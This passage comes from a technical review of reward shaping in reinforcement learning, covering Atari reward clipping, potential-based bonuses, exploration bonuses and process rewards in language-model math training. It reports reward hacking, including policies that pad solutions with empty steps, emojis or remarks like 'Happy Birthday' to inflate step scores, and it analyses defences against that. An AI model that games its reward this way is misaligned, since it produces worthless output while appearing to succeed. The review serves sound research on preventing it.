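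The Star Gunner result is harder to interpret because the Pop-Art agent scored less than random play, which looks more like a failure to learn than competent pursuit of the wrong goal. The two agents differ in how they learn as well as in what they maximise, so a score gap on any one game doesn't isolate the effect of clipping.

### Why the distorted objective sometimes won

In Time Pilot, both agents learned sensible behaviour. The Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and moves the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more points in the long run.

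Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to short planning horizons. Both agents used γ = 0.99, so they effectively optimised only about the next 12 seconds. At the usual Atari rate of about 15 actions per second, a reward 12 seconds away has about 16% of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward a minute away has about 0.01%. The Pop-Art agent learned from the true rewards but gave almost no weight to what happened after it reached the next level. Clipping removed the attraction of the mothership's large, immediate reward, which happened to offset some of the harm from the short horizon.

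The "unclipped" agent was not maximising the true objective either. Castro points out that researchers report the undiscounted score, while most agents maximise a discounted one. Removing clipping but keeping discounting does not necessarily bring behaviour closer to what the designers want.

### One agent for all the games

In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) tested both methods together, which makes it easier to separate clipping's effect on stability from its effect on the objective. They trained one agent to play all 57 games using IMPALA, a system that gathers experience from many games in parallel.

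Clipping, like any per-step cap, lets a game's total reward grow with the number of rewards, so games with frequent rewards have more influence on the shared network. Hessel and colleagues corrected for this by giving each game its own mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ).

| Agent | Clipped rewards | Unclipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | about 60% | near 0% |
| IMPALA with PopArt | 110% | 101% |

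The figures are median human-normalised scores. When clipping was removed without PopArt, the agent learned nothing on at least half of the games. With PopArt, removing clipping lowered the median by only about nine points. In a separate evaluation after training, the drop was about four points when games began with random starts and eight when they began from positions reached by human players. Most of the benefit of clipping in this experiment therefore came from controlling the size of the updates, which PopArt could do without changing the objective.

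PopArt also gave the network a separate value prediction for each game, which might have helped by itself. But an agent trained with separate predictions and no rescaling did slightly worse than plain IMPALA.

### Clipping as a built-in assumption

Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) again found the remaining advantage of clipping in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They treated clipping as an inductive bias, an assumption built into a learning system that helps when it fits the problem. They replaced each of several hand-made Atari settings with something the agent could learn or adapt for itself. They trained a separate agent for each game and averaged the results over eight runs.

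The adaptive replacements mostly matched or beat the hand-made settings, except that clipping still did significantly better than PopArt overall. But PopArt did much better on several games, including Centipede, where the clipped agent got stuck in a poor strategy. Agents trained on raw rewards with no rescaling did very badly.

The paper suggests that clipping does more than control the scale of the rewards. It may be easier for an agent to learn to score often, and changing the rewards can also affect how the agent explores and how much risk it takes. The agents in this comparison adjusted their own discount factors during training, and clipping still performed better. A fixed, short horizon is therefore unlikely to account for the whole advantage, although it may still explain individual games such as Time Pilot.

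The same paper tested the adaptive agent and the agent with the usual Atari settings on 28 simulated control tasks, without further tuning, and the adaptive agent did much better. This suggests that assumptions from one domain may not hold in another, but it is not evidence against clipping in particular, because rewards in those tasks already lie between 0 and 1 and clipping them to the range from −1 to 1 has no effect.

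### Target compression

Later agents that learned from unclipped scores mostly used a different method. Pohlen and colleagues passed the value predictions through a curve that grows more and more slowly:

h(z) = sign(z)·(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z.

A value of 1 becomes 0.42 and a value of 1,600 becomes about 55. The larger value is then about 130 times the smaller one instead of 1,600 times, but the order is the same. The agent undoes the compression before adding the next reward and then applies it again, so the training target is h(R + γ·h⁻¹(Q)), where Q is the compressed value of the best next action. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021) calls this target compression and describes it as the dominant way of handling unclipped Atari rewards. Agent57, which the paper lists as the state of the art at the time, used it.

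Pohlen and colleagues prove that compression leaves the best policy unchanged if the game is deterministic. If outcomes are random, compression can change which option the agent prefers. For example, a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 120 points averages 60 points, which is better than a certain 50, but its average compressed value is 5.6, compared with 6.6 for the certain 50. Pohlen and colleagues also prove that learning with random outcomes converges to a single solution, but for their curve the proof requires a discount factor γ below about 0.02, and they used 0.999.

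Their agent beat an average human on 40 of 42 games. It also learned from human demonstrations, so the result can't be attributed to compression alone. In tests on six games, performance fell significantly when they removed the compression or replaced it with Pop-Art. They suspected that Pop-Art did worse because the demonstrations put very large rewards into the training data from the start, before its running averages could adjust.

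Pop-Art and target compression both struggle when rewards grow within a single game. Dann and Thangarajah built a game that begins as Pong and switches to Atlantis, with rewards about 1,000 times larger, once the player has scored 10 points. Pop-Art made no meaningful progress beyond the Pong stage, probably because the first large rewards raised σ so much that the agent stopped learning from single points, which it still needed to reach Atlantis. Target compression got somewhat further. In a version of Pong where each point scored doubled later rewards, both methods essentially failed. Agents trained with clipped rewards are less prone to this problem because no reward they receive exceeds 1.

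*Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) compared clipping with Pop-Art, with target compression using a similar curve, and with a new scaling method. Clipping gave the highest mean score across the 57 games, with one run per game, even though it makes games such as Bowling and Skiing impossible to solve. In Ms. Pac-Man, pursuing the clipped reward could lead to a higher total score than pursuing the real one, the reverse of the 2016 result. The 2021 agent was stronger, with a longer horizon and five times as much training data, so the effect of clipping seems to depend on the agent as well as the game.

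They also built an agent that could switch between clipped and unclipped rewards. It learned ten sets of value predictions, one for each type of reward at each of five discount factors. Before every episode, a selection algorithm chose the set most likely to produce a high unclipped score. When the researchers balanced the sizes of the ten learning signals, this agent clearly outperformed the versions with a single objective. They attribute much of the improvement to its ability to pursue clipped rewards when doing so raised the unclipped score.

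## Progress and exploration bonuses in classical reinforcement learning

The Atari agents in the last section learned only from the game's score. When a score rarely changes, researchers often add an auxiliary reward for making progress or exploring. These bonuses and two defences against their misuse predate language models. One defence makes the bonuses cancel out over an episode (one complete attempt at the task). The other adjusts the bonus's weight during training so that it does not reduce task performance.

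### The bicycle agent

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it could collect the bonus while approaching the goal and then move away without penalty.

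A per-step cap would not have helped, for the same reason as with the robot that made messes to clean up. A cap on the total bonus would have stopped further laps from earning anything after some point, but to set it the designers would have had to know how much bonus a ride would collect if it didn't exploit the reward.

### Paying for differences in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that needs no limit. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the primary reward plus

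F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. A move to a better state earns a bonus, and the move back costs as much, apart from discounting.

In a simple example, an agent starts in state A and can move to B and then to C. From C it can either return to A or finish at the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, every other move gives −1, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The direct route has a total reward of −1 − 1 + 10 = 8, and each extra lap reduces the total by 3.

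Adding a one-sided bonus of 3 for each of the moves from A to B and from B to C makes a lap worth 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, so the agent does better by going round again. Setting the potentials to 0 at A, 3 at B, 6 at C and 0 at the goal corrects this. The two forward moves still earn a bonus of 3 each, but returning to A or moving to the goal now incurs a penalty of 6.

| Route | Primary reward only | One-sided bonus | Difference of potentials |
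|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| One lap, then the goal | 5 | 17 | 5 |
| Ten laps, then the goal | −22 | 44 | −22 |

The corrected totals equal the primary reward, and the agent still gets early guidance because its first step forward now earns 2 instead of −1.

The γ in the formula matters when later rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.9, the bonuses on a lap are 2.7, 2.4 and −6, and their discounted sum is 2.7 + 0.9·2.4 − 0.81·6 = 0. If the designer left γ out of the formula and gave bonuses of 3, 3 and −6, the discounted sum would be 0.84, so the agent would get a small net bonus for every lap.

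### Why the best policy stays the same

The cancellation works for any route. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it out for an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_N. The discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)].

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves, and with the same discount both times. Only the two ends remain:

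total bonus = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the final potential is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot influence. The same sum can start at any state along the way. Write Q(s, a) for the reward the agent can expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. With the bonus it becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The amount subtracted depends on the state but not on the action, so all the actions available in a state lose the same amount and the best one remains the best. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, notes that the identity also holds for policies that are not optimal. A policy that comes close to the best total with the bonus therefore comes equally close without it.

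This result is much stronger than the bound for capped rewards in the first section, which allowed a loss as large as the extra auxiliary reward a policy could collect. Here every policy collects the same total auxiliary reward, so the loss is zero however large the potentials are.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it by a positive factor, can make a worse policy optimal in some task. Caps and gates may still be safe for a particular task, but the designer has to know something about the task to be sure.

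### The end of the episode

The potential of the final state is easy to overlook. In an example by Grześ, an agent in a state with potential 0 has two actions, both of which end the episode. The first gives no reward and leads to a state with potential 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and leads to a state with potential 10. With the bonus, the first action returns 1,000γ and the second returns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the unrewarded action whenever γ is above about 0.1.

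Setting the final potential to zero solves the problem, because the bonus for the last move then subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up. Cancelling that bonus instead does not, because the states just before the end can have equally misleading potentials. The rule also applies to episodes cut short by a time limit, where the final state is the one in which the agent happens to stop. Any other constant would work as well without discounting, but with discounting, a constant c would add γᴺc to the return of an N-step episode. Since this amount depends on the episode's length, the agent could gain by finishing sooner or later.

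### A safe potential can still be a poor guide

The theorem establishes which policy is best but does not guarantee that training will find it quickly. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with these bonuses makes the same updates as an agent that has no bonus but starts with the potentials added to its initial value estimates. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at the values, which speeds up learning if it is good and has to be unlearned if it is bad. Suppose the designer of the three-state loop gave a potential of 20 to a dead end next to A. The agent would gain 20 on entering and lose 20 on leaving, and it would have to experience that loss, probably several times, before it learned to stay away.

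The ideal potential for a state is its value, meaning the best total reward still obtainable from it. Every state would then have a value of zero under the new reward, which would make learning easy. But a designer who knew these values would hardly need to train an agent, so in practice designers use rough estimates. Ng and colleagues tested one on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time. They set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the expected total reward for getting there, and also tried half that amount.

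Since an incorrect potential does not change the best policy, designers can take the potential from a fallible source. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to supply it for agents that otherwise receive a reward only when they succeed. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that takes images as well as text, and keeps improving the potential during training. It relies on a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that extends the guarantee to potentials that change over time. As the sum above shows, the shaping reward must then use the same potential for a state when the agent leaves it as when the agent arrived.

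### Bonuses for exploration

An exploration bonus, or intrinsic reward, is extra reward an agent gets for reaching unfamiliar states. It is most useful in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent acting at random almost never scores. A widely used version is random network distillation (RND). For each screen the agent sees, one network is trained to predict the output of a second network, whose random weights stay fixed, and the prediction error is the bonus. The error is large on new screens and shrinks as the agent sees them again.

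This bonus depends on everything the agent has seen so far and is not a difference of potentials, so it can change which policy is best. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta et al., 2024) describes the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent that earns a bonus for unpredictable sights stays in front of a screen of flashing random images. RND is less prone to this problem, but it makes agents noticeably risk-seeking once they have used up the easy novelty.

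Forbes and colleagues found a way to convert such bonuses into potential form. The agent collects its bonuses throughout the episode, and their total, adjusted for discounting, is subtracted at the last step. In two small environments, a grid with a locked door and a walk along a cliff, this kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and in some cases sped up training.

Correcting the exploration bonus worked less well in a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods there: deducting the bonus at the end of the episode, deducting it after a fixed delay, and fading it to zero during training. All three preserve the best policy, but none did better than RND with no correction. Discounting may be one reason that deducting the bonus at the end caused trouble. At γ = 0.99, cancelling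 a bonus of 1 received 1,000 steps earlier takes a deduction of about 23,000.

The same paper proposes a more selective correction, ADOPS. It keeps separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus, and changes the bonus only where it would alter which actions the agent prefers. ADOPS did beat plain RND in Montezuma's Revenge. An exact version would need the true value of every state, so the practical version uses estimates from the agent's critics.

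### A constraint that protects the task reward

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, control the weight of the exploration bonus without changing its form. They keep the usual sum of task reward and weighted bonus but require the resulting policy to earn as much task reward as the best policy trained on task reward alone. Because that amount is unknown in advance, their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), trains a second policy on only the task reward and uses it as the reference.

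The first policy, which also receives the bonus, maximises (1 + α) times the task reward plus the bonus. The multiplier α changes during training by the rule

α ← α − β(J_mixed − J_task),

where J_mixed and J_task are the task rewards that the two policies earn and β is a step size. If the policy with the bonus falls behind, the bracket is negative and α rises, so the bonus counts for less. If it pulls ahead, α falls. Chen and colleagues started with α = 0.5, which gives the task reward a weight of 1.5 against 1 for the bonus.

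In practice they estimate the term in brackets, because playing enough games with both policies at every update would take too much compute. The policies take turns to play, and each also learns from the other's games. This approximation is reasonable only while the two policies behave similarly.

EIPO compares the average performance of two policies, so unlike a gate, it can keep applying the bonus on tasks where every attempt fails. When neither policy earns any task reward, the bracket is zero and α stays the same, so the bonus continues to guide exploration.

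Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO on a small map with a rewarding location at the top and a corridor at the bottom. Objects in the corridor changed position in every episode, so they never became familiar. An agent with a fixed RND bonus was drawn to the corridor and earned less than an agent without any bonus. EIPO did better than both. Its α fell for roughly the first half-million steps, levelled off as the agent found the reward, and rose after about a million steps.

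They then trained agents on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game and method, and reported the "probability of improvement", roughly the chance that a run of one method outscores a run of another on a randomly chosen game. Against no bonus, the fixed bonus scored 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52) and EIPO scored 0.65 (0.62 to 0.67). EIPO also beat the fixed bonus on this measure, and scored 0.59 against a bonus that faded on a preset schedule.

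This experiment includes all three kinds of training run called for in the first section: no auxiliary reward, a fixed one, and a controlled one. The fixed bonus was about as likely to hurt as to help. It did much better than no bonus in Montezuma's Revenge and much worse in James Bond. Controlling its weight produced a gain over no bonus, so the auxiliary reward was worth adding here, but only with the defence in place. The measure reflects only how often one method beats another, so 0.65 could correspond to large or small improvements in score.

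EIPO also rescaled the task rewards and kept its two policies similar, so Chen and colleagues tested whether either change might have produced some of the gain. Measured against an agent with no bonus, a fixed bonus with rescaled task rewards did only slightly better than the original RND agent. A method that kept two policies similar but had no constraint did no better than that. EIPO still did better when they tuned the weight of the fixed bonus separately for a handful of games. In most games α rose over time, but in some it fell, which may be why a preset schedule did worse.

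A defence like this could have done better on the easy games by losing the benefit of exploration on the hard ones. Chen and colleagues checked this on the games where the fixed bonus beat no bonus. On a scale relative to the agent without a bonus, the mean score was 385 for plain RND, 427 for RND with rescaled task rewards, and 436 for EIPO. The confidence interval for EIPO ran from 109 to 875, which is too wide to rank the three methods, but there is no sign that the constraint removed the benefit of exploration. The method that kept the policies similar without the constraint scored only 1.5.

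EIPO has no guarantee like that of Ng and colleagues, as Forbes and colleagues point out in both papers. Its reference policy is still in training, and if that policy is poor, the constraint is easy to satisfy. EIPO's gains over the other methods were also less consistent in preliminary tests with a different exploration bonus. Chen and colleagues suggest that either that bonus was weaker or EIPO's settings depend on which bonus is used.

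### Potentials in language-model training

When a language model writes an answer, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, as Yang and colleagues set out. The text only grows, so the model can never return to an earlier state as the bicycle did by riding in circles, but it can pad its answer and collect another bonus with every extra step. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes a similar point about reward functions that language models write for other agents. Bonuses that repeat at every step can favour longer episodes, and even a one-off milestone bonus can change which route an agent prefers.

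Rewarding differences in potential removes the incentive to pad, because the total depends on the endpoints and not on the number of steps. The Delta method of Gao and colleagues, covered in the next section, also uses differences. But GRPO normally gives each response a single total reward, so the exact form proposed by Ng and colleagues has no effect there.

For example, suppose the potential estimates the chance that the answer will be correct, starting at 0.3 for the prompt. In a correct response it rises to 0.6 and 0.9, then drops to the required 0 at the end, so the bonuses are 0.3, 0.3 and −0.9. In a wrong response it goes to 0.5, 0.1 and 0, so the bonuses are 0.2, −0.4 and −0.1. Both sets add up to −0.3. The total reward falls from 1 to 0.7 for the correct response and from 0 to −0.3 for the wrong one, and GRPO removes this shift when it subtracts the group mean. The bonuses can help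 only if the algorithm credits each step separately, in which case the −0.4 would mark where the second response went wrong.

If a designer skipped the final deduction, the bonuses would add up to 0.6 and −0.2, for total rewards of 1.6 and −0.2. Because the bonuses would now differ between responses, they could affect GRPO, but the model could also gain reward by writing text that the estimator overrates. This damage is limited because, with a potential between 0 and 1, the bonuses of two responses can differ by at most 1, however long the responses are.

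Recent work on language models accordingly borrows the form of the bonus without relying on the theorem. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, rewards the change in a potential between two points in a response. The potential at each point is the outcome reward of a probe taken there. The paper uses the theorem to support the design but not as a guarantee, because GRPO normalises the signal across whole responses and the probe only approximates the value of a state. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses a potential to describe a good step reward for formal proofs, which would be positive while the proof is valid, negative at the first error and zero afterwards. The true potential is unknown there too, so the paper claims no formal guarantee.

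*Length Value Model* (2026) considers a potential based on a token-by-token length model, which would give feedback on length without directly rewarding short answers. It recommends training the length model first and then freezing it, because the standard guarantee does not directly apply if the potential changes with the policy. Devlin and Kudenko's theorem is more permissive but compatible with this recommendation. If the potential changes only between responses, the potentials within each response still cancel, but a change between arriving at a state and leaving it can leave a remainder for the policy to exploit.

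The constraint in EIPO could also be applied to language models. Chen and colleagues point out that it is not specific to exploration and suggest using it to balance other auxiliary rewards. The reference would be a second policy trained on correctness alone, which would add to the memory and compute use that GRPO was meant to reduce.

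## Step-by-step rewards in mathematics training

Mathematics problems with known answers allow a nearly ideal primary reward. A program compares the policy's final answer with the right one, and apart from lucky guesses, the policy has to solve the problem to get a match. However, this reward is sparse, which Gao and colleagues tried to remedy by adding scores for individual steps. Their experiments are the clearest case of an accurate primary reward combined with an auxiliary reward that a policy can exploit.

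### Where the step scores came from

Gao and colleagues used PPO to train six Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. All six could already follow instructions, and four specialised in mathematics.

The researchers built the process reward model without human graders. Qwen2-7B-Instruct generated 16 answers to each training question, and they kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers. The same model generated eight continuations from each step of an answer. If any of the eight reached the right answer, the step counted as correct. The process reward model learned to predict these labels and gave each step a score of at most 1.

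This way of labelling can count a step as correct even if it contributes nothing, because the label records whether the solution can still succeed. For example, a capable model can continue from an empty step such as "Solve." to the right answer.

### The padding hack

When the researchers added the raw step scores to the correctness reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy began to write longer answers with many more steps. In a problem about finding the tenth term of a sequence, its solution opened with "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which scored 0.96 to 0.98 despite containing no mathematics. Later steps shrank to single words and an emoji, which scored only 0.12 to 0.20 but still added to the total. The solution's return was 146.42, as mentioned in the first section, and a return that high takes at least 140 steps.

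A correct answer had a weight of 5, so six empty steps at 0.9 each earned more than solving the problem. A larger weight would only have raised the number of empty steps needed to exceed it.

Gao and colleagues measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, in two ways. For greedy accuracy, the model always picks the most likely next token, and for sampling accuracy, it picks tokens at random according to its predicted probabilities. Before training, the model's greedy accuracy was 24.90%. Training on correctness alone raised it to 30.58%. Training on correctness plus the raw step scores lowered it to 11.16% after one pass through the training questions, and later passes lowered it further.

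### Clip and Delta on a five-step solution

Suppose a process reward model scores the five steps of a solution 0.90, 0.80, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.60, and the third step contains a mistake. To evaluate a step, PPO compares the sum of the rewards from that step onwards with the critic's prediction. The table lists this sum as the step's credit, leaving out the correctness reward, which adds the same amount to every credit. The Clip threshold is η = 0.7.

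| Step | Score | Raw credit | Clip reward | Clip credit | Delta reward | Delta credit | Credit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 3.55 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 2.65 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.85 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.65 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1.55 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Clip gives a step with score r a reward of min(r − η, 0). With η = 0.7, an extra step adds nothing to the total if it scores at least 0.7 and lowers it if it scores less, so padding can never raise the total. For example, adding an emoji with a score of 0.20 would lower it by 0.50.

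Clip could also discourage useful steps. A difficult but necessary step might score 0.50 and lower the total reward by 0.20. Since a correct answer is worth 5, the step still raises the expected reward if it increases the chance of success by more than 4 percentage points. Most necessary steps would do that on a problem the policy has a reasonable chance of solving. On a problem it almost never solves, hardly any step would, and the policy earns the most reward on average by writing one safe sentence and guessing. Clip therefore replaces a strong incentive to pad with a weaker incentive to write too little. How much weaker depends on η, whose value Gao and colleagues do not state.

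Other designers have chosen penalty-only rewards for the same reason. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, gives a step −1 for patterns such as repeatedly running the same command, and 0 otherwise.

Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The next-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing because the correctness reward already covers it. In the example, the rewards add up to 0.10 + 0.50 − 0.65 + 0.95 = 0.90, the first step's score. All other scores cancel, so the total stays below 1 however long the solution is.

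Each step before the last gets a credit equal to its own score, because the same cancellation works from any starting point. This holds even though the individual rewards look perverse, with step 2 earning 0.50 because step 3 is bad. Gao and colleagues prove the result in an appendix. The policy update formula after their proof also credits the last step with its score, which contradicts the theorem and appears to be a slip.

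Delta resembles the potential-based bonuses of the last section but subtracts in the opposite order. A step's credit therefore depends on what the policy writes, and the guarantee that such bonuses leave the best policy unchanged does not apply.

The fixed total also protects less than it seems to, because PPO acts on each step's credit. When a policy is ready to write its last step, that step would be credited with correctness only, but an empty step before it would be credited with correctness plus a score of perhaps 0.95. Delta therefore leaves a small incentive to delay the last step. Applying Clip first removes this incentive, since no step can then get a positive credit from the process reward model. Clip alone also penalises steps 1 and 2 for the mistake in step 3, whereas the combination puts the whole penalty on step 3, as the last column shows.

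### What the defences gained

The table shows the MATH results for Qwen2-1.5B, in per cent.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correctness only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| With an outcome reward model | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| With raw step scores, after one pass | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| With Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| With Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

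The outcome reward model, which predicts whether the whole answer is right, made no difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that it provided no useful information beyond the result of a program that checks the answer.

Adding the raw step scores lowered greedy accuracy by 19 points compared with rewarding correctness alone. Clip and Delta each recovered nearly all of that loss or slightly more than all of it. It is less clear whether the step scores were worth adding. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, the model trained with both Clip and Delta solved 43 more of the 5,000 test problems, a gain of 0.86 points, while the one trained with Clip alone solved 14 fewer. A score near 31% has a standard error of about 0.65 points from the choice of test problems alone, and results would also vary between training runs. Gao and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars.

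They repeated the comparison on the other five models. The next table shows the change in MATH accuracy, in percentage points, from adding step scores, with both Clip and Delta applied, to the correctness reward.

| Model | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.86 | +1.15 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | +0.68 | +1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +0.44 | +0.41 |
| Qwen2-7B | +0.40 | +1.78 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | −0.42 | +0.97 |
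| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +0.22 | +1.27 |

The average gain was 0.4 points for greedy accuracy and 1.2 for sampling accuracy. The one drop in greedy accuracy is about as small as the gains and could easily be noise. The sampling result is more convincing, because if each model were equally likely to gain or lose, the chance of all six gaining would be only 1 in 64.

The chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts hardly changed (−0.18 to +0.44 points). The step scores seem to have made the policies more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve, without helping them solve many new ones.

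### Why averaging and length penalties failed

Two simpler defences are dividing the step scores by the number of steps and deducting a fixed amount for each step. Gao and colleagues tested both on solutions they had padded by hand. They added nonsense steps to the end, repeated a step from the middle, or repeated the last sentence, and checked whether the padded solution received a higher reward than the original.

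Dividing by the number of steps gives the average score, which rises whenever the policy repeats a step that scores above the average. For example, a solution with scores of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.95 averages 0.75. Repeating the last step three more times raises the average to 0.85. In the test, repeating the last sentence enough times earned a higher reward than the original solution.

A fixed deduction fails when the repeated text scores more than the deduction. With a deduction of 0.50 per step, an empty step that scores 0.95 still earns 0.45. A deduction large enough to prevent this would give almost every genuine step a negative reward. The length penalty favoured all three kinds of padding. A later section covers further problems with penalising the length of the whole answer.

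Gao and colleagues also tried standardising the step scores during training, but this only delayed the damage. Greedy accuracy fell from 29.66% after two passes through the questions to 12.36% after five.

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) found a similar problem with averages in training on questions with images. When the average step score was added to the reward for the answer, the model quickly learned to write whatever the process reward model scored as correct. The paper instead proposes a method that looks for relative drops in the scores within a solution, which depend less on the solution's length.

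### Scoring a solution by its worst step

By 2025 many developers had given up on process reward models for training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that the DeepSeek team found them good at choosing the best of several finished answers, but not useful enough in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the computation they required. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) notes that interest declined once training on outcomes alone gave strong results.

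Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argued that adding up the step scores caused the problem. When developers use a process reward model to choose among finished answers, they usually rate each answer by its lowest step score. PURE, the method mentioned in the first section, also uses the lowest score during training. Every step up to and including the worst one is credited with the worst step's score, and later steps get zero. In the five-step example, the first three steps would each get 0.30 and the last two would get zero.

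To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues approximate the minimum by a weighted sum. Each score rᵢ becomes

rᵢ* = rᵢ·exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T),

so the lowest scores get nearly all the weight when T is small. With their setting of T = 0.1, the example adds up to 0.32 instead of 0.30.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems. With summed step scores, training collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 the average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. This happened even when a tenth of the problems also had a reward for the right answer. Using the minimum step score instead of the sum kept training stable for over 200 updates. The best saved model reached 49.3% with step scores alone, 48.3% with rewards for correct answers alone, and 53.3% with step scores plus rewards for correct answers on a tenth of the problems.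 The runs with step scores needed about 30% as many updates to match the accuracy of training on correct answers alone.

The five-point gain from combining the rewards is less reliable than it looks because most of it comes from AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was about 0.6 points. But Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, gained 3.8 points on average and improved on four of the five benchmarks, so the benefit does not depend on AMC23 alone.

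Using the lowest step score as the reward also delayed reward hacking without preventing it. With step scores alone, the policy began to exploit them at update 270, writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model reads a solution from left to right, so it cannot tell that no mathematics will follow, and a harmless remark has no low-scoring step. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) also trained on step scores alone and got near-perfect scores with accuracy close to zero, even when the lowest step score was the reward. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) found that a process reward model trained without labels led to less frequent and less severe hacking than one trained with them, but did not eliminate it.

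In Cheng and colleagues' main run, correct answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems were enough to keep training stable. When they doubled the weight of the step scores on Qwen2.5-7B, however, training collapsed at update 365 even with the correct answers. The policy had started to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer-checking program accepted. The first of these appeared only five updates before the collapse.

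### Using step scores only where they help

Another option is to limit when the step scores apply. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) used them only for prompts where every sampled answer was wrong, which is when plain GRPO provides no learning signal. This reverses the gate described in the first section. A policy can still gain by writing empty steps on problems it always fails, but that incentive disappears once one answer is right. Only one of the process reward models in the comparison clearly improved on plain GRPO, so restricting when the scores applied did not make up for a poor reward model.

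Designers can also remove the process reward, which scores individual steps, partway through training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested this on models that edit video with software tools. When the process reward had a fixed weight, the model kept gathering evidence late in training but often stopped before producing a result. Its process reward rose while its task reward fell. Fading the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 avoided this, but the average score of 0.568 was again only slightly above the 0.559 from training on the outcome alone.

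### CAPO

Later methods replaced the small process reward model with a large general-purpose model that reads the whole solution. *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a model with 70 or 72 billion parameters to list the wrong steps. In the main experiments, the model wrote four critiques of each solution, and a vote among them decided which steps counted as wrong.

CAPO then gives each token a reward of 2 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is incorrect, and subtracts 1 if the token is in a wrong step. Tokens in a wrong step of a correct solution therefore get 1, which is more than the 0 for tokens in a sound step of an incorrect solution. Like Clip, CAPO gives no bonus for good steps.

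GRPO-style training compares each token's reward with the average, which can turn the absence of a penalty into a bonus. Suppose every answer to a hard problem is wrong, and half of all the tokens are in wrong steps. Tokens in wrong steps get a reward of −1 and the rest get 0. The mean is then −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so tokens in sound steps get an advantage of +1. They get it whether or not they help solve the problem, so training favours easy statements.

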